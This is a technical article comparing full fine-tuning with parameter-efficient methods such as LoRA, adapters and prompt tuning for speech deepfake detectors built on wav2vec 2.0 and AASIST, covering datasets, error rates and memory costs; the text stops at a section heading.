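# Detecting fake speech with pretrained speech models: parameter-efficient adaptation compared with full fine-tuning

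## Fake speech, pretrained speech models and how detectors are scored

Speech deepfake detection means deciding whether a recording contains a real person's voice or speech that software has generated or altered. Much of the research grew out of efforts to protect automatic speaker verification, which a bank, for example, uses to check a caller's identity by voice, and the field still uses terms from that work. A recording of a real person speaking is called *bona fide* speech, while synthesised or converted speech is called *spoofed*, "fake" or "deepfake" speech. An *attack* is one system or method for generating spoofed speech, and an *unseen attack* is one with no examples in the detector's training data.

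Most current detectors start from a speech foundation model, a large neural network pretrained on unlabelled recordings and reused for many tasks. Full fine-tuning turns such a model into a detector by continuing to train all its parameters, typically about 317 million, on labelled real and fake clips. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning uses fewer resources because it keeps most of the model fixed and trains a small set of added or selected parameters, often about 1% as many. Examples include low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and other adapters. New attacks appear all the time, so the most important comparison is how well each method detects attacks not seen in training, and published studies disagree about which does better.

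### How software makes fake speech, and what gives it away

Two techniques produce the fakes in the standard research datasets. Text-to-speech generates a voice reading written text, and voice conversion makes a recording of one speaker sound like another. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes both and notes that attackers can combine them. Speaker verification also has to withstand human mimics and replayed recordings of the genuine speaker, but neither involves synthesis, so detectors of synthetic speech do not target them.

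In 2019, Wang and colleagues still considered text-to-speech and voice conversion attacks generally beyond a lay person's ability. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote in *ASVspoof 2021* that attackers could mount them with "readily available software toolkits and consumer devices". Human listeners already could not tell the best of the 2019 fakes from real speech, so a detector has to work from traces that people may not hear.

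Such traces can lie in the spectrum (which frequencies are present, and how strongly) or in time (how the sound develops from one moment to the next). Where they lie depends on the attack, according to *AASIST* (Jung, Heo and colleagues, 2021). The paper's own detector had an error rate that varied by attack, from 0.00% on the easiest of the 13 attacks in one test set to 3.40% on the hardest. This variation in traces is the main reason unseen attacks are hard to detect. A detector may learn the traces of six synthesisers very well and still miss speech from a seventh that leaves different ones.

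Early detectors used hand-designed features to find these traces. The features condensed the spectrum into a few coefficients, which a fairly simple statistical model then classified (*Experimental Study*, 2024). Each type of feature had many settings to choose. Later networks learned their own features from the raw waveform, but they could train only on the field's small labelled datasets, a limit that pretrained speech models removed.

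### wav2vec 2.0 and its relatives

Most of this literature builds on wav2vec 2.0, which Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) developed at Facebook AI for speech recognition. They wanted a network that would learn the structure of speech from audio alone, so that a recogniser would then need very few transcripts.

The model processes audio in two stages. First, seven convolutional layers slide along the raw waveform in steps of 20 milliseconds, turning each stretch of about 25 milliseconds into a vector of 512 numbers. A second of speech becomes about 49 vectors, each reflecting only its own stretch. A transformer then puts these vectors in context. The large version has 24 transformer blocks of width 1,024, meaning that each vector now contains 1,024 numbers. In every block, an attention step updates each vector using information from all the others, and a feed-forward step with an inner width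 of 4,096 then processes each vector separately.

Nearly all of the model's 317 million parameters are in those blocks. Each block has four 1,024 × 1,024 matrices for the attention step and two 1,024 × 4,096 matrices for the feed-forward step, or about 12.6 million weights. All 24 blocks together have about 302 million.

Pretraining works by hiding parts of the speech. Baevski and colleagues pick 6.5% of the time steps at random as starting points and mask ten steps from each. The stretches may overlap, and in the end about 49% of the steps are hidden, in runs that average 299 milliseconds. Meanwhile a separate module rounds each output of the convolutional stage to the nearest item in a learned inventory of speech units, with up to 102,400 possible units. For every hidden step the transformer must then pick out the true unit from 101 candidates: the right one and 100 distractors from other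 hidden steps of the same recording. The loss for a hidden step *t* is

$$\mathcal{L}_m = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde q \in Q_t} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde q)/\kappa)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the transformer's output at that step, $q_t$ the true unit, $Q_t$ the set of 101 candidates, sim the cosine similarity between two vectors, and $\kappa$ a constant set to 0.1. If the model gave every candidate equal probability, the loss would be ln 101, or about 4.6. It falls towards zero as the probability of the true unit approaches 1. The distractors come from the same speaker and microphone as the true unit, so the network has to use the surrounding speech to tell them apart. A second loss term encourages the model to use the whole inventory of units.

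This pretraining requires no transcripts or examples of fake speech. When training for detection begins, the model has processed thousands of hours of human speech but no labelled fakes.

Two multilingual versions of wav2vec 2.0 have similar names. Conneau, Baevski and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning for Speech Recognition*, used the same pretraining task on 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages and released the result as XLSR-53. Babu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *XLS-R*, used it on 436,000 hours in 128 languages, with most of the speech coming from the European Parliament. XLS-R comes in three sizes, and the smallest, XLS-R (0.3B), has the same layers, width and parameter count as XLSR-53. So when a paper reports using "wav2vec 2.0 XLSR" with 317 million parameters, the reader cannot tell which model it used.

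XLSR-53 and XLS-R are often confused. *Low-rank Adaptation Method for Wav2vec2-based Fake Audio Detection* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2023) cites the XLS-R paper for the model's parameter count, but describes a model trained on 56,000 hours of audio in 53 languages, which is XLSR-53. It is unclear how much this confusion distorts comparisons between detectors. In speech recognition, XLS-R (0.3B) had a word error rate on noisy telephone speech that averaged 1.4 points lower than XLSR-53's. In fake speech detection, the best settings in *Experimental Study* gave error rates of 0.26% with XLSR-53 and 0.29% with XLS-R (0.3B), a negligible difference. But that test used the same dataset for training and evaluation, and XLS-R's pretraining audio, eight times as much as XLSR-53's, would more plausibly help on unfamiliar recordings.

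WavLM, from Microsoft, is the other common front end. In *WavLM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) kept most of the wav2vec 2.0 architecture but changed the training task. They mixed noise or a second speaker into less than half the length of some training clips. The network has to predict labels for hidden parts of the original speech, so it must separate the main speaker from everything else. The labels come from automatic clustering, and the training audio totals 94,000 hours.

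### The usual detector

A detector built on one of these models has two parts. The speech foundation model, or front end, turns audio into features. A much smaller classifier, the back end, turns the features into a score used to judge whether the speech is real or fake. The best-known back end is AASIST, which Jung and colleagues designed to detect spectral and temporal traces of fake speech together. The original version had only 297,000 parameters, including its own small front end for processing raw waveforms.

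Tak, Todisco and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0*, replaced that small front end with XLS-R (0.3B) and trained all the system's parameters jointly. This made wav2vec 2.0 with AASIST, fully fine-tuned, the baseline that later work tries to beat. A clip goes through this system as follows.

1. The system cuts or repeats the clip to about four seconds, and the front end turns it into 201 vectors of 1,024 numbers. An added layer shrinks each vector to 128 numbers.
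2. A small convolutional network converts these into a two-dimensional map, with features along one axis and time along the other.
3. AASIST builds two graphs from the map. The nodes of the spectral graph stand for positions on the feature axis, and the nodes of the temporal graph for moments in time. Within each graph every node connects to every other, and attention weights set how much each pair matters.
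4. A pooling step scores the nodes and keeps the top half, 21 spectral and 33 temporal ones.
5. AASIST joins the survivors into one graph, so that a spectral oddity can be related to a moment in time. An extra "stack" node collects information from all the others and sends none back. Two parallel branches do this work, and the network keeps the larger of their two responses at each point, so a trace that only one branch picks up still counts.
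6. The final layer takes the maximum and the average over the nodes, together with the stack node, and outputs scores for "bona fide" and "spoofed".

The spectral axis in the original AASIST held frequency bands, but when AASIST is placed behind wav2vec 2.0, that axis holds learned features. The graph built on it is still called "spectral", although it no longer represents frequency bands.

Replacing the old front end with wav2vec 2.0 greatly reduced errors. Tak and colleagues trained on clean speech and tested on speech that had passed through telephone networks. With the same back end and the same added noise in training, the error rate was 7.65% with the old front end and 0.82% with wav2vec 2.0. On a second test set, with compressed audio and more than 100 attacks, their best result was 2.85%, while every version with the old front end had an error rate of at least 20%. The 2.85% result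 depends on a type of training noise that suits compressed audio. With the type that suits telephone speech, the error rate on the same set was 6.64%. Tak and colleagues also point out that their system used a great deal of extra pretraining audio that most rivals did not have.

AASIST seems to contribute less than its elaborate design suggests. When Tak and colleagues replaced it with a pooling layer, a single graph layer and a linear layer, the two error rates rose only to 1.19% and 4.38%. In *SpAArSIST*, Firc, Staněk and colleagues (2026) replaced the pooling back end with a plain average over time, which has no trainable parameters. The error rose from 4.49% to 4.72% on one test set and fell from 4.64% to 4.29% on another. They also found that common public versions of AASIST contain a setting that makes the attention in the stack node close to a plain average. AASIST remains a standard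 baseline in 2026, but its roughly 612,000 parameters in their system amount to only about 0.2% of the front end's 317 million, and most of the detector's ability comes from the front end. How the front end is adapted is therefore likely to matter more than the choice of classifier.

### Equal error rate

A detector gives each clip a score and labels the clip real if the score is above a chosen threshold θ. Let $P_{fa}(θ)$ be the share of fake clips that score above θ, and $P_{miss}(θ)$ the share of real clips that do not. Raising θ lowers $P_{fa}$ and raises $P_{miss}$. The equal error rate (EER) summarizes this trade-off in one number, the value of the two rates at the threshold where they are equal.

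Suppose a test has 1,000 real and 1,000 fake clips. At some threshold the detector accepts 50 of the fake clips and rejects 50 of the real ones. Both error rates are 5%, so the EER is 5%. A lower EER is better, and random scores give about 50%.

Researchers like the EER because they can compute it without picking a threshold. Its main weakness is that the threshold at which the errors balance can be found only with the correct labels, while a working detector needs a threshold fixed in advance. Firc and colleagues report that one of their simplified back ends ranked clips better than ordinary AASIST on recordings from outside the training dataset; its EER was 2.26%, half that of ordinary AASIST. With the threshold fixed beforehand, however, it performed much worse, with a detection cost (a weighted sum of the two kinds of error) of 1.876, against 0.291 for ordinary AASIST.

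The EER also does not account for how rare fakes are. If 10 calls in 10,000 are fake, a detector operating at an EER of 5% catches nine or ten of them and wrongly flags about 500 genuine calls.

Small differences in EER can also be misleading. Jung and colleagues retrained an earlier detector, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights, and the EER ranged from 1.19% to 2.06%. Many papers report a single run or the best of three, so a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point between their results may be luck.

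### The datasets

Most studies train on the "logical access" (LA) part of ASVspoof 2019, a public dataset from the research initiative that runs the field's main detection challenges. Its training set has 2,580 real clips and 22,800 fakes from six attacks, four of them text-to-speech and two voice conversion. The voices come from 107 English speakers recorded in a chamber built to suppress echoes. The table gives the set sizes reported by Wang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and *Generalizable speech deepfake detection via meta-learned LoRA* (Laakkonen, Kukanov and Hautamäki, 2025).

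| Dataset | Real clips | Fake clips | Attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASVspoof 2019 LA, training | 2,580 | 22,800 | 6 |
| ASVspoof 2019 LA, development | 2,548 | 22,296 | the same 6 |
| ASVspoof 2019 LA, evaluation | 7,355 | 63,882 | 13 |
| ASVspoof 2021 LA, evaluation | 14,816 | 133,360 | 13 |
| ASVspoof 2021 DF, evaluation | 14,869 | 519,059 | over 100 |
| ASVspoof 5, evaluation | 138,688 | 542,086 | 32 in the whole dataset |
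| In-The-Wild | 19,963 | 11,816 | not reported |
| FakeAVCeleb | 10,209 | 11,335 | 1 |

ASVspoof 2021 added harder tests but no new training data. For the LA set, the organisers sent audio from the 2019 speakers and 13 evaluation attacks through real internet and telephone connections, including calls from a mobile phone in Spain. For the DF ("deepfake") set, they compressed the audio with formats people use online, such as mp3 and m4a, and added material from two voice conversion contests.

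ASVspoof 5 has about 2,000 crowdsourced speakers in many different acoustic conditions, and it includes adversarial attacks, which are fakes deliberately altered to get past a detector. In-The-Wild has 37.9 hours of real and fake audio of celebrities and politicians. FakeAVCeleb is a video dataset based on 500 celebrity clips, but speech researchers use only the sound. MLAAD, the Multi-Language Audio Anti-Spoofing Dataset, collects text-to-speech output in many languages and has grown over several releases. It contains no real speech, so testers must add some from elsewhere. Newer collections such as Deepfake-Eval-2024 gather fakes that were already in circulation.

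### Same-corpus and cross-corpus tests

A same-corpus test uses the evaluation part of the dataset that supplied the training data. In ASVspoof 2019, the training and evaluation parts share no speakers, and 11 of the 13 evaluation attacks use algorithms that do not occur in training. Even a same-corpus test on this dataset therefore mostly measures how well a detector handles unseen attacks. Good detectors now have error rates below 1% on it.

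Laakkonen, Kukanov and Hautamäki note that those scores do not carry over to other datasets. In their companion paper, *Mixture of Low-Rank Adapter Experts in Generalizable Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), they fully fine-tuned XLSR-53 and AASIST on ASVspoof 2019 LA. The EER was 0.28% on that dataset's evaluation part, 14.03% on In-The-Wild and 23.88% on ASVspoof 5.

Differences other than new attacks may contribute to that rise. A cross-corpus test, which uses a dataset that supplied no training data, also changes the speakers, microphones, rooms, compression and sometimes the language. Any of these changes can cause errors in a detector trained only on clean studio English.

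ASVspoof 2021 LA allows a fairly clean measurement of one of these factors, transmission, because its organisers balanced speakers and attacks across the transmission conditions, so any difference between conditions must come from the transmission itself. Tak and colleagues trained one version of their detector without added noise. Its EER was 0.26% on untransmitted audio and 7.84% on calls sent through the public telephone network, a thirtyfold increase with no new attacks. Training with added noise reduced the EER on the telephone calls to 0.56%. A method can therefore greatly improve a cross-corpus score by making the detector less sensitive to recording conditions, without making it any better at recognising unfamiliar synthesis.

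The choice of training data matters as well. Firc and colleagues trained XLS-R and AASIST on ASVspoof 5, which has varied recordings. They measured 4.49% on that dataset and almost the same, 4.64%, on In-The-Wild. The otherwise similar system above had 14.03%, but the two also differ in front end and in the use of added noise, so the gap cannot be attributed to training data alone.

Papers differ on which tests they count as in-domain and which as cross-corpus. ASVspoof 2021 supplied no training data, which makes it cross-corpus by the definition above. Yet its LA set shares speakers and attacks with the 2019 evaluation set, and Laakkonen and colleagues count both 2021 sets as "in-domain". That label is generous for the DF set, because Liu and colleagues found that the systems in the 2021 challenge coped reasonably well with its compression but failed to generalise across its source datasets.

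## How full fine-tuning and the lighter methods change the model

Full fine-tuning and the lighter methods differ in which parameters they can change, and therefore in how far the front end can move from its pretrained state. The lighter methods also save memory and training time, but these savings are much smaller than the reduction in trained parameters.

### Full fine-tuning

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the detector scores a batch of clips and a loss function measures how wrong the scores are. The backward pass then works from the output towards the input and computes a gradient for each trainable parameter: how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Finally, an optimiser moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Detection studies mostly use Adam or its close relative AdamW. For a parameter θ with gradient *g*, Adam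 keeps two running averages,

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2,$$

and changes θ by roughly $-\eta\, m/\sqrt{v}$, where η is the learning rate. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ gives parameters steps of similar size whether their gradients are large or small. The price is two extra numbers in memory for every trained parameter.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all 317.8 million parameters of a detector built from wav2vec 2.0 and AASIST. On the ASVspoof 2019 LA training set, that is about 12,500 adjustable parameters per clip. El Kheir, Ritter-Guttierez and colleagues (2025), in *A Parameter-Efficient Multi-Scale Convolutional Adapter for Synthetic Speech Detection*, call full fine-tuning prone to overfitting when labelled data is limited. The high ratio of parameters to clips is a common reason to expect lighter methods to cope better with unseen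 attacks, but it is not conclusive. The parameters start from useful values, training changes them in small steps (Laakkonen and colleagues kept the learning rate at or below 0.00001), and large networks often generalise well with far more parameters than examples.

### A frozen front end

The opposite extreme is to freeze the speech foundation model, which serves as the front end, and train only the back end. For AASIST, that means training about 447,000 parameters. The backward pass can stop at the front end. If the training recipe adds no random noise to the clips, a laboratory can run the front end once on each clip and reuse the stored features throughout training.

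The drawback of a frozen front end is that the back end can use only what the pretrained features contain. wav2vec 2.0's pretraining task does not reward the network for preserving the faint traces that a synthesiser leaves. Some traces survive anyway, since a frozen front end is still useful for detection, but no back end can recover a trace that is lost in an early block. The remaining methods adapt the front end itself while training a fraction of the parameters that full fine-tuning does.

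### Bias-only tuning

Most layers in a transformer compute *y* = *Wx* + *b*, where *W* is a large matrix of weights and *b*, the bias, is a single vector. *BitFit* (2021) introduced a method that freezes the weight matrices of a text model and trains only the biases and the final classifier. The biases made up less than 0.1% of the model's parameters.

The proportion is about the same in XLSR-53. Each transformer block has 4 × 1,024 biases in its attention matrices, 4,096 + 1,024 in its feed-forward layers and 2 × 1,024 in its normalisation layers. That makes 11,264 per block and 270,336 across the 24 blocks. El Kheir and colleagues report 0.28 million for the whole front end, and the remainder comes from layers outside the blocks.

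A bias adds the same vector to a layer's output for every input, so training the bias cannot change how the layer combines its inputs. It can shift values up or down before a nonlinear step, which makes some existing features activate more easily and others less. This suits a task for which the pretrained model already has the right features but their relative strengths need adjusting.

### Prompt tuning

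Prompt tuning leaves every existing parameter unchanged and adds to the input. In *Prompt Tuning for Audio Deepfake Detection*, Oiso, Matsunaga and colleagues (2024) inserted a few trainable vectors, called prompts, into the sequence of features inside the front end. Each prompt contains 1,024 numbers, as does each vector that represents speech, but the prompts correspond to no sound. In each attention step, the transformer can mix information from the prompts into the speech vectors, so training the prompts changes how the frozen transformer processes the speech.

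Tuning five prompts trains 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 parameters, whereas training the whole detector involves 317,837,834. Oiso and colleagues found that adding more prompts soon stopped helping, and they recommend at most about ten. They used prompt tuning to adapt an existing detector to new recordings, with as few as ten labelled clips. El Kheir and colleagues used it for a harder task, turning a pretrained speech model into a detector.

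Prompts also make the sequence longer. Adding five prompts to a four-second clip increases it from 201 vectors to 206, which is trivial here. The increase can matter more in language models, because prompts use up part of a limited input length.

### Bottleneck adapters

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted small new networks between the layers of a frozen text model. Each of these adapters takes a vector *h* of *d* numbers and computes

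$$h' = h + W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{down}}\,h + b_1) + b_2.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ projects the vector down to *m* numbers, with *m* much smaller than *d*. The adapter then applies a simple nonlinearity, σ, to each number separately. $W_{\text{up}}$ projects the result back to *d* numbers, which the adapter adds to the original vector. The narrow middle is called the "bottleneck", and its width *m* sets the size of the adapter.

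Adding the original vector back lets training begin from a network that behaves like the pretrained one, because *h'* is almost equal to *h* if both matrices start close to zero. Houlsby and colleagues found that the model sometimes failed to train when the adapters started too far from the identity function.

Their design places two adapters in each transformer block, one after the attention step and one after the feed-forward step, and also trains the scales and biases of the normalisation layers. Each adapter has 2*md* + *d* + *m* parameters. With *d* = 1,024 and *m* = 64, that is 132,160 per adapter, or 6,343,680 for the 48 adapters in 24 blocks. The normalisation layers add 98,304, which brings the total to 6.44 million, the same figure El Kheir and colleagues give for this method on XLSR-53.

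An adapter of this kind processes each moment of the recording separately, and the frozen attention steps relate the moments to one another. El Kheir and colleagues' MultiConvAdapter puts convolutions inside the bottleneck, so it can also respond to patterns over time.

### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation changes the weight matrices themselves, but only in a restricted way. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, kept a pretrained matrix *W* fixed and learned the change to it as a product of two thin matrices:

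$$h = Wx + BAx$$

If *W* is a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix and the rank *r* is 4, then *A* is 4 × 1,024 and *B* is 1,024 × 4. Multiplying *A* by the input *x* gives four numbers, each measuring how strongly *x* points in one learned direction. *B* uses these numbers as weights in a sum of four learned output directions, which the layer adds to its usual output. Unlike a trained bias, this addition depends on the input, but it can respond to only four input directions out of 1,024, whereas full fine-tuning can respond to all of them.

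LoRA rests on the hypothesis that adapting a pretrained model to a new task requires only low-rank changes to its weights. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for GPT-3, whose matrices are 12,288 wide. However, the hypothesis depends on the task, so good results on text do not establish that it holds for detecting synthetic speech. Applying LoRA at full rank to every weight matrix and training the biases too allows roughly the same changes as full fine-tuning.

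**Starting from zero.** At the start of training, *A* holds random numbers and *B* holds only zeros. Their product is zero, so the adapted model initially gives exactly the same output as the pretrained one. If both matrices started at zero, they would never learn anything, as the gradients show. Write *G* for the gradient that full fine-tuning would compute for *W*. Leaving out a constant factor, the gradients for the two LoRA matrices are

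$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = B^{\top} G.$$

If *B* starts at zero, the gradient for *A* is zero at the first step, but the gradient for *B* is not. That first step changes *B*, so both can be trained from the second step on. If *A* also started at zero, both gradients would stay at zero.

Under plain gradient descent, the first step of full fine-tuning changes *W* in proportion to −*G*. The first step of LoRA changes it in proportion to −*GA*ᵀ*A*, which keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along the four directions in *A*. For this reason, He, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe LoRA as a gradient compressor in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*. The four directions are not fixed, because *A* also changes during training.

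**The scaling factor.** In practice LoRA multiplies the added term by α/*r*, where α is a constant that the researcher chooses:

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

Dividing by the rank is meant to keep the size of the change about the same at different ranks, so that researchers can try a new rank without retuning every other setting. He and colleagues cite evidence that a constant α can cause LoRA to settle on low-rank solutions even when the rank is large, and that α = 2*r*, which makes the multiplier 2 at every rank, works better. Laakkonen and colleagues write that they fixed "the scaling factor" at 2 for ranks from 2 to 16, but elsewhere they give α itself as 2. If α is 2 and their code divides by the rank as usual, the multiplier falls from 1 at rank 2 to 0.125 at rank 16, so their comparison varies the multiplier as well as the rank.

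With Adam, changing α has much the same effect as changing the learning rate, and He and colleagues found LoRA more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting. Full fine-tuning is less sensitive to it, according to earlier work they review. In their detection studies, El Kheir and colleagues and Laakkonen and colleagues both trained LoRA with the same learning rates as full fine-tuning. A rate that works for 317 million pretrained weights may not work for LoRA's two thin matrices, one of which starts at zero, so these comparisons may understate what well-tuned LoRA can do.

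### Merging the change into the model

After training, *BA* is a fixed matrix of the same size as *W*. An engineer can therefore compute

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

once, store *W'* in place of *W*, and delete *A* and *B*. The result is an ordinary wav2vec 2.0 with slightly different weights. It needs exactly as many operations per clip as the original, so LoRA adds no cost at detection time. Merging is cheap too. For 96 matrices of width 1,024 at rank 4 it takes about 400 million multiplications, less than a hundredth of what the transformer needs to score one four-second clip. Subtracting the same product restores the pretrained weights, which allows a service to swap one adaptation for another.

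Bottleneck adapters cannot be merged into the pretrained weights. The nonlinearity between the two projections makes the adapter's effect vary with the input in a way no single matrix can reproduce, so the adapters have to stay in the network and run on every clip. The same is true of MultiConvAdapter, and of a mixture of LoRA experts in which a small router weights each LoRA module separately for every input. Prompts have to stay in the input sequence, but trained biases replace the old ones.

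Hu and colleagues measured how much unmerged adapters slow down GPT-2 Medium, a text model with 24 blocks of width 1,024, like the large wav2vec 2.0. Processing one text of 128 tokens took 19.8 milliseconds without adapters and 23.9 or 25.8 milliseconds with them, depending on the design, an increase of 21% or 30%. When the model processed 16 longer texts at once, adapters of the same size added only 5% or 8%. Adapters do little arithmetic, but each can run only after the layer before it finishes, and this delay is most noticeable when the hardware has little work to run in parallel, as when a bank screens one call at a time. Even then, a few extra milliseconds on a four-second clip will rarely decide which method to use.

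A model with merged LoRA matrices contains only one adaptation, so a service that applies different adaptations to clips in the same batch has to keep the matrices separate, which adds some computation.

### Counting the parameters

Laakkonen and colleagues add LoRA to the four attention matrices in each of the 24 blocks: the query, key and value matrices, which determine what each vector takes from the others, and the output matrix that follows them. Each LoRA module has two thin matrices of 1,024 × *r* numbers. At rank 4 the total is

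$$24 \times 4 \times 2 \times 1{,}024 \times 4 = 786{,}432.$$

Training AASIST's 447,000 parameters as well brings the total to 1.23 million, or 0.39% of the 317.8 million trained in full fine-tuning. The number of LoRA parameters grows in proportion to the rank. At rank 16 it is 3.15 million, and the total with AASIST is 3.59 million. El Kheir and colleagues report 3.15 million for the same setup because they don't count AASIST, which is also why they list zero trained parameters for their frozen front end.

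Some published counts are harder to reproduce. Wang and colleagues report 1.6 million trained parameters for LoRA on wav2vec 2.0 at rank 4, and they base their claim of a 198-fold reduction on that count. But they say they applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices, which should give 393,216. The different back end cannot explain the gap, because its size is fixed, while the reported count roughly doubles each time the rank doubles. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Lialin, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) compared reported and actual counts across the wider literature on parameter-efficient fine-tuning and found that such discrepancies are common.

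The lighter methods typically train about 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning, but some train more. *KanAdapter* (2026) trains 17 million, or about 5% of the 319 million trained in full fine-tuning, and El Kheir and colleagues compare their method with an earlier adapter that trains 50 million.

LoRA can change many weights while training few parameters, because the product *BA* generally alters every entry of the matrix it modifies. The 96 attention matrices have 100.7 million weights, so after merging, rank-4 LoRA has changed about 32% of the detector's weights. However, having few trained parameters limits the number of independent ways in which those weights can change.

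### Memory and storage

A 32-bit number takes 4 bytes. During training with Adam, each trained parameter needs 4 bytes for its value, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the two running averages, or 16 bytes in all. A frozen parameter needs only the 4 bytes for its value. For full fine-tuning the total is

$$317.8 \text{ million} \times 16 \text{ bytes} \approx 5.1 \text{ GB}.$$

For LoRA at rank 4, the 317.4 million frozen parameters take 1.27 GB and the 1.23 million trained ones take 0.02 GB, for a total of about 1.3 GB. This part of the memory cannot shrink much further because the frozen weights account for nearly all of it. Lowering the rank to 2 saves about 6 MB.

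Many training programs use 16-bit numbers for part of the work. This doesn't reduce the memory calculated above for full fine-tuning. In the standard arrangement that *ZeRO* (2019) describes, each parameter has a 16-bit value and gradient, plus a 32-bit copy of the value and the two averages in 32-bit form, which again adds up to 16 bytes. Using 16-bit numbers does reduce the memory needed for LoRA, because frozen weights need no 32-bit copy. At 2 bytes each, they take about 0.63 GB.

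The table applies the same 32-bit calculation to the other methods. Its trained-parameter counts cover only the front end, while its memory and file sizes also include AASIST.

| Method | Trained parameters in front end | Weights, gradients and Adam averages | File to save | Extra work per clip after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 317.4 million | 5.1 GB | 1.27 GB | none |
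| Frozen front end | 0 | 1.28 GB | 1.8 MB | none |
| Prompt tuning, 5 vectors | 5,120 | 1.28 GB | 1.8 MB | slightly longer input |
| Bias-only tuning | 0.28 million | 1.28 GB | 2.9 MB | none |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 0.79 million | 1.29 GB | 4.9 MB | none if merged |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 3.15 million | 1.33 GB | 14 MB | none if merged |
| Bottleneck adapters, width 64 | 6.44 million | 1.38 GB | 28 MB | two small networks per block |

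Smaller files are the most dependable advantage of the lighter methods. A laboratory that keeps 20 versions of a detector, say one for each new family of attacks, needs about 25 GB for fully fine-tuned copies. With rank-4 LoRA, it needs one copy of the pretrained model and 20 files of 5 MB, or less than 1.4 GB in all. Updating a machine that already has the pretrained model means sending only 5 MB. The adaptation must stay in its own file for this to work, because a merged model is as large as a fully fine-tuned one.

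### What stays expensive

The calculation so far leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass produces and the backward pass uses. Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ladder Up, Memory Down* that activations often take up the most memory when training language models. LoRA does little to reduce this memory use.

Sung, Cho and Bansal (2022), in *LST*, use a simplified network to explain why freezing weights saves only some of the memory used in training. Each layer computes σ(*Wa* + *b*) from an input *a*. The backward pass uses the stored input *a* to compute the gradient for *W*, and the slope of σ at the values from the forward pass to carry the gradient to the layer below. Freezing *W* removes the need to store *a*, but the slopes must stay in memory if any lower layer has trainable parameters. Since the inputs and slopes take up about equal space,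 freezing saves at most half of the activation memory. LoRA saves less than that for the matrices it modifies, because the gradient for its trainable matrix *A* depends on the layer's input. In Sung and colleagues' tests on text models, methods of this kind reduced total training memory by only about 26%.

Oiso and colleagues' measurements on a wav2vec 2.0 detector show the effect. Full fine-tuning took 17 GB of GPU memory. Training only the detector's last linear layer, with 322 parameters, took 4.1 GB. Training only the five prompts took twice as much, 8.3 GB, although their 5,120 parameters need almost no memory themselves. This is because the prompts enter near the beginning of the network, so the backward pass must go through the whole transformer to reach them. Subtracting the 5.1 GB and 1.3 GB calculated above leaves about 12 GB for activations and overheads in full fine-tuning and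 7 GB in prompt tuning. This reduction of roughly 40% is within Sung and colleagues' limit of one half.

The memory needed for activations depends on the number and length of the clips in a batch and is hard to predict. Red Hat (2026) publishes a formula for language models that multiplies the number of layers, the number of vectors in the batch, the model's width and the bytes per number. For 16 four-second clips in wav2vec 2.0, it gives 0.3 GB. Red Hat mentions that other guides multiply this result by 10 to 30, which gives 3 to 9.5 GB, much closer to what Oiso and colleagues' figures imply. It is therefore safer to measure memory use over a few training steps before buying hardware.

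Activations can take up most of the memory used in training, even with LoRA. In *FedQuad*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train RoBERTa-large, a text model of similar size, on batches of 32 texts. According to their detailed measurements, activations took 15.9 GB of the 17.4 GB in use, though their introduction gives the total as 11.5 GB. They also found that the position of the LoRA modules affected memory use more than their number. In a 12-layer model, adapting only the four layers nearest the input used 93% of the memory needed to adapt all 12. Adapting only the four nearest the output used 46.5%, because the backward pass could stop early. The equivalent for a speech detector would be to adapt only the upper blocks of wav2vec 2.0, but this could miss traces that only the lower blocks could pick up.

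Sung and colleagues avoid the backward pass through the large model by training a small side network that takes the output of each frozen block as input. This reduced memory use by 69%, but the side network has to run alongside the large model at detection time.

Training time also falls proportionally less than the number of trained parameters. A training step of full fine-tuning is usually estimated to use a third of its arithmetic on the forward pass, a third on carrying gradients down through the layers and a third on computing gradients for the weights. LoRA avoids most of the last third but still needs the other two. Li and colleagues measured a 30% reduction in training time per batch, close to this estimate, and Hu and colleagues measured a 25% gain in training speed on GPT-3.

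LoRA may not speed up smaller training jobs. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) reports that on an A100, a data-centre GPU, LoRA's forward and backward passes sometimes took longer than those of full fine-tuning. *LoRAFusion* (2025) attributes the overhead to memory traffic, because each LoRA module reads and writes large activation arrays to do very little arithmetic on them. Whether LoRA trains a speech detector faster therefore depends on the GPU, the batch size and the software, so measured training times for detectors are a better guide than the number of trained parameters.

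None of these methods makes the finished detector smaller or faster. Every clip still passes through all 24 transformer blocks, and the device still has to hold about 318 million weights in memory, or 1.27 GB in 32-bit numbers. A phone that cannot run a fully fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 detector therefore cannot run the LoRA version either.

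## Tests on the training corpus: accuracy, time and memory

In 2023, Wang and colleagues added LoRA to a wav2vec 2.0 detector, which to their knowledge nobody had done before for fake speech. They trained and tested on ASVspoof 2019 LA, and LoRA came close to the accuracy of full fine-tuning in less than half the training time. In later tests on the same dataset, LoRA's error rate has ranged from slightly lower than that of full fine-tuning to ten times as high.

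### The first LoRA detector

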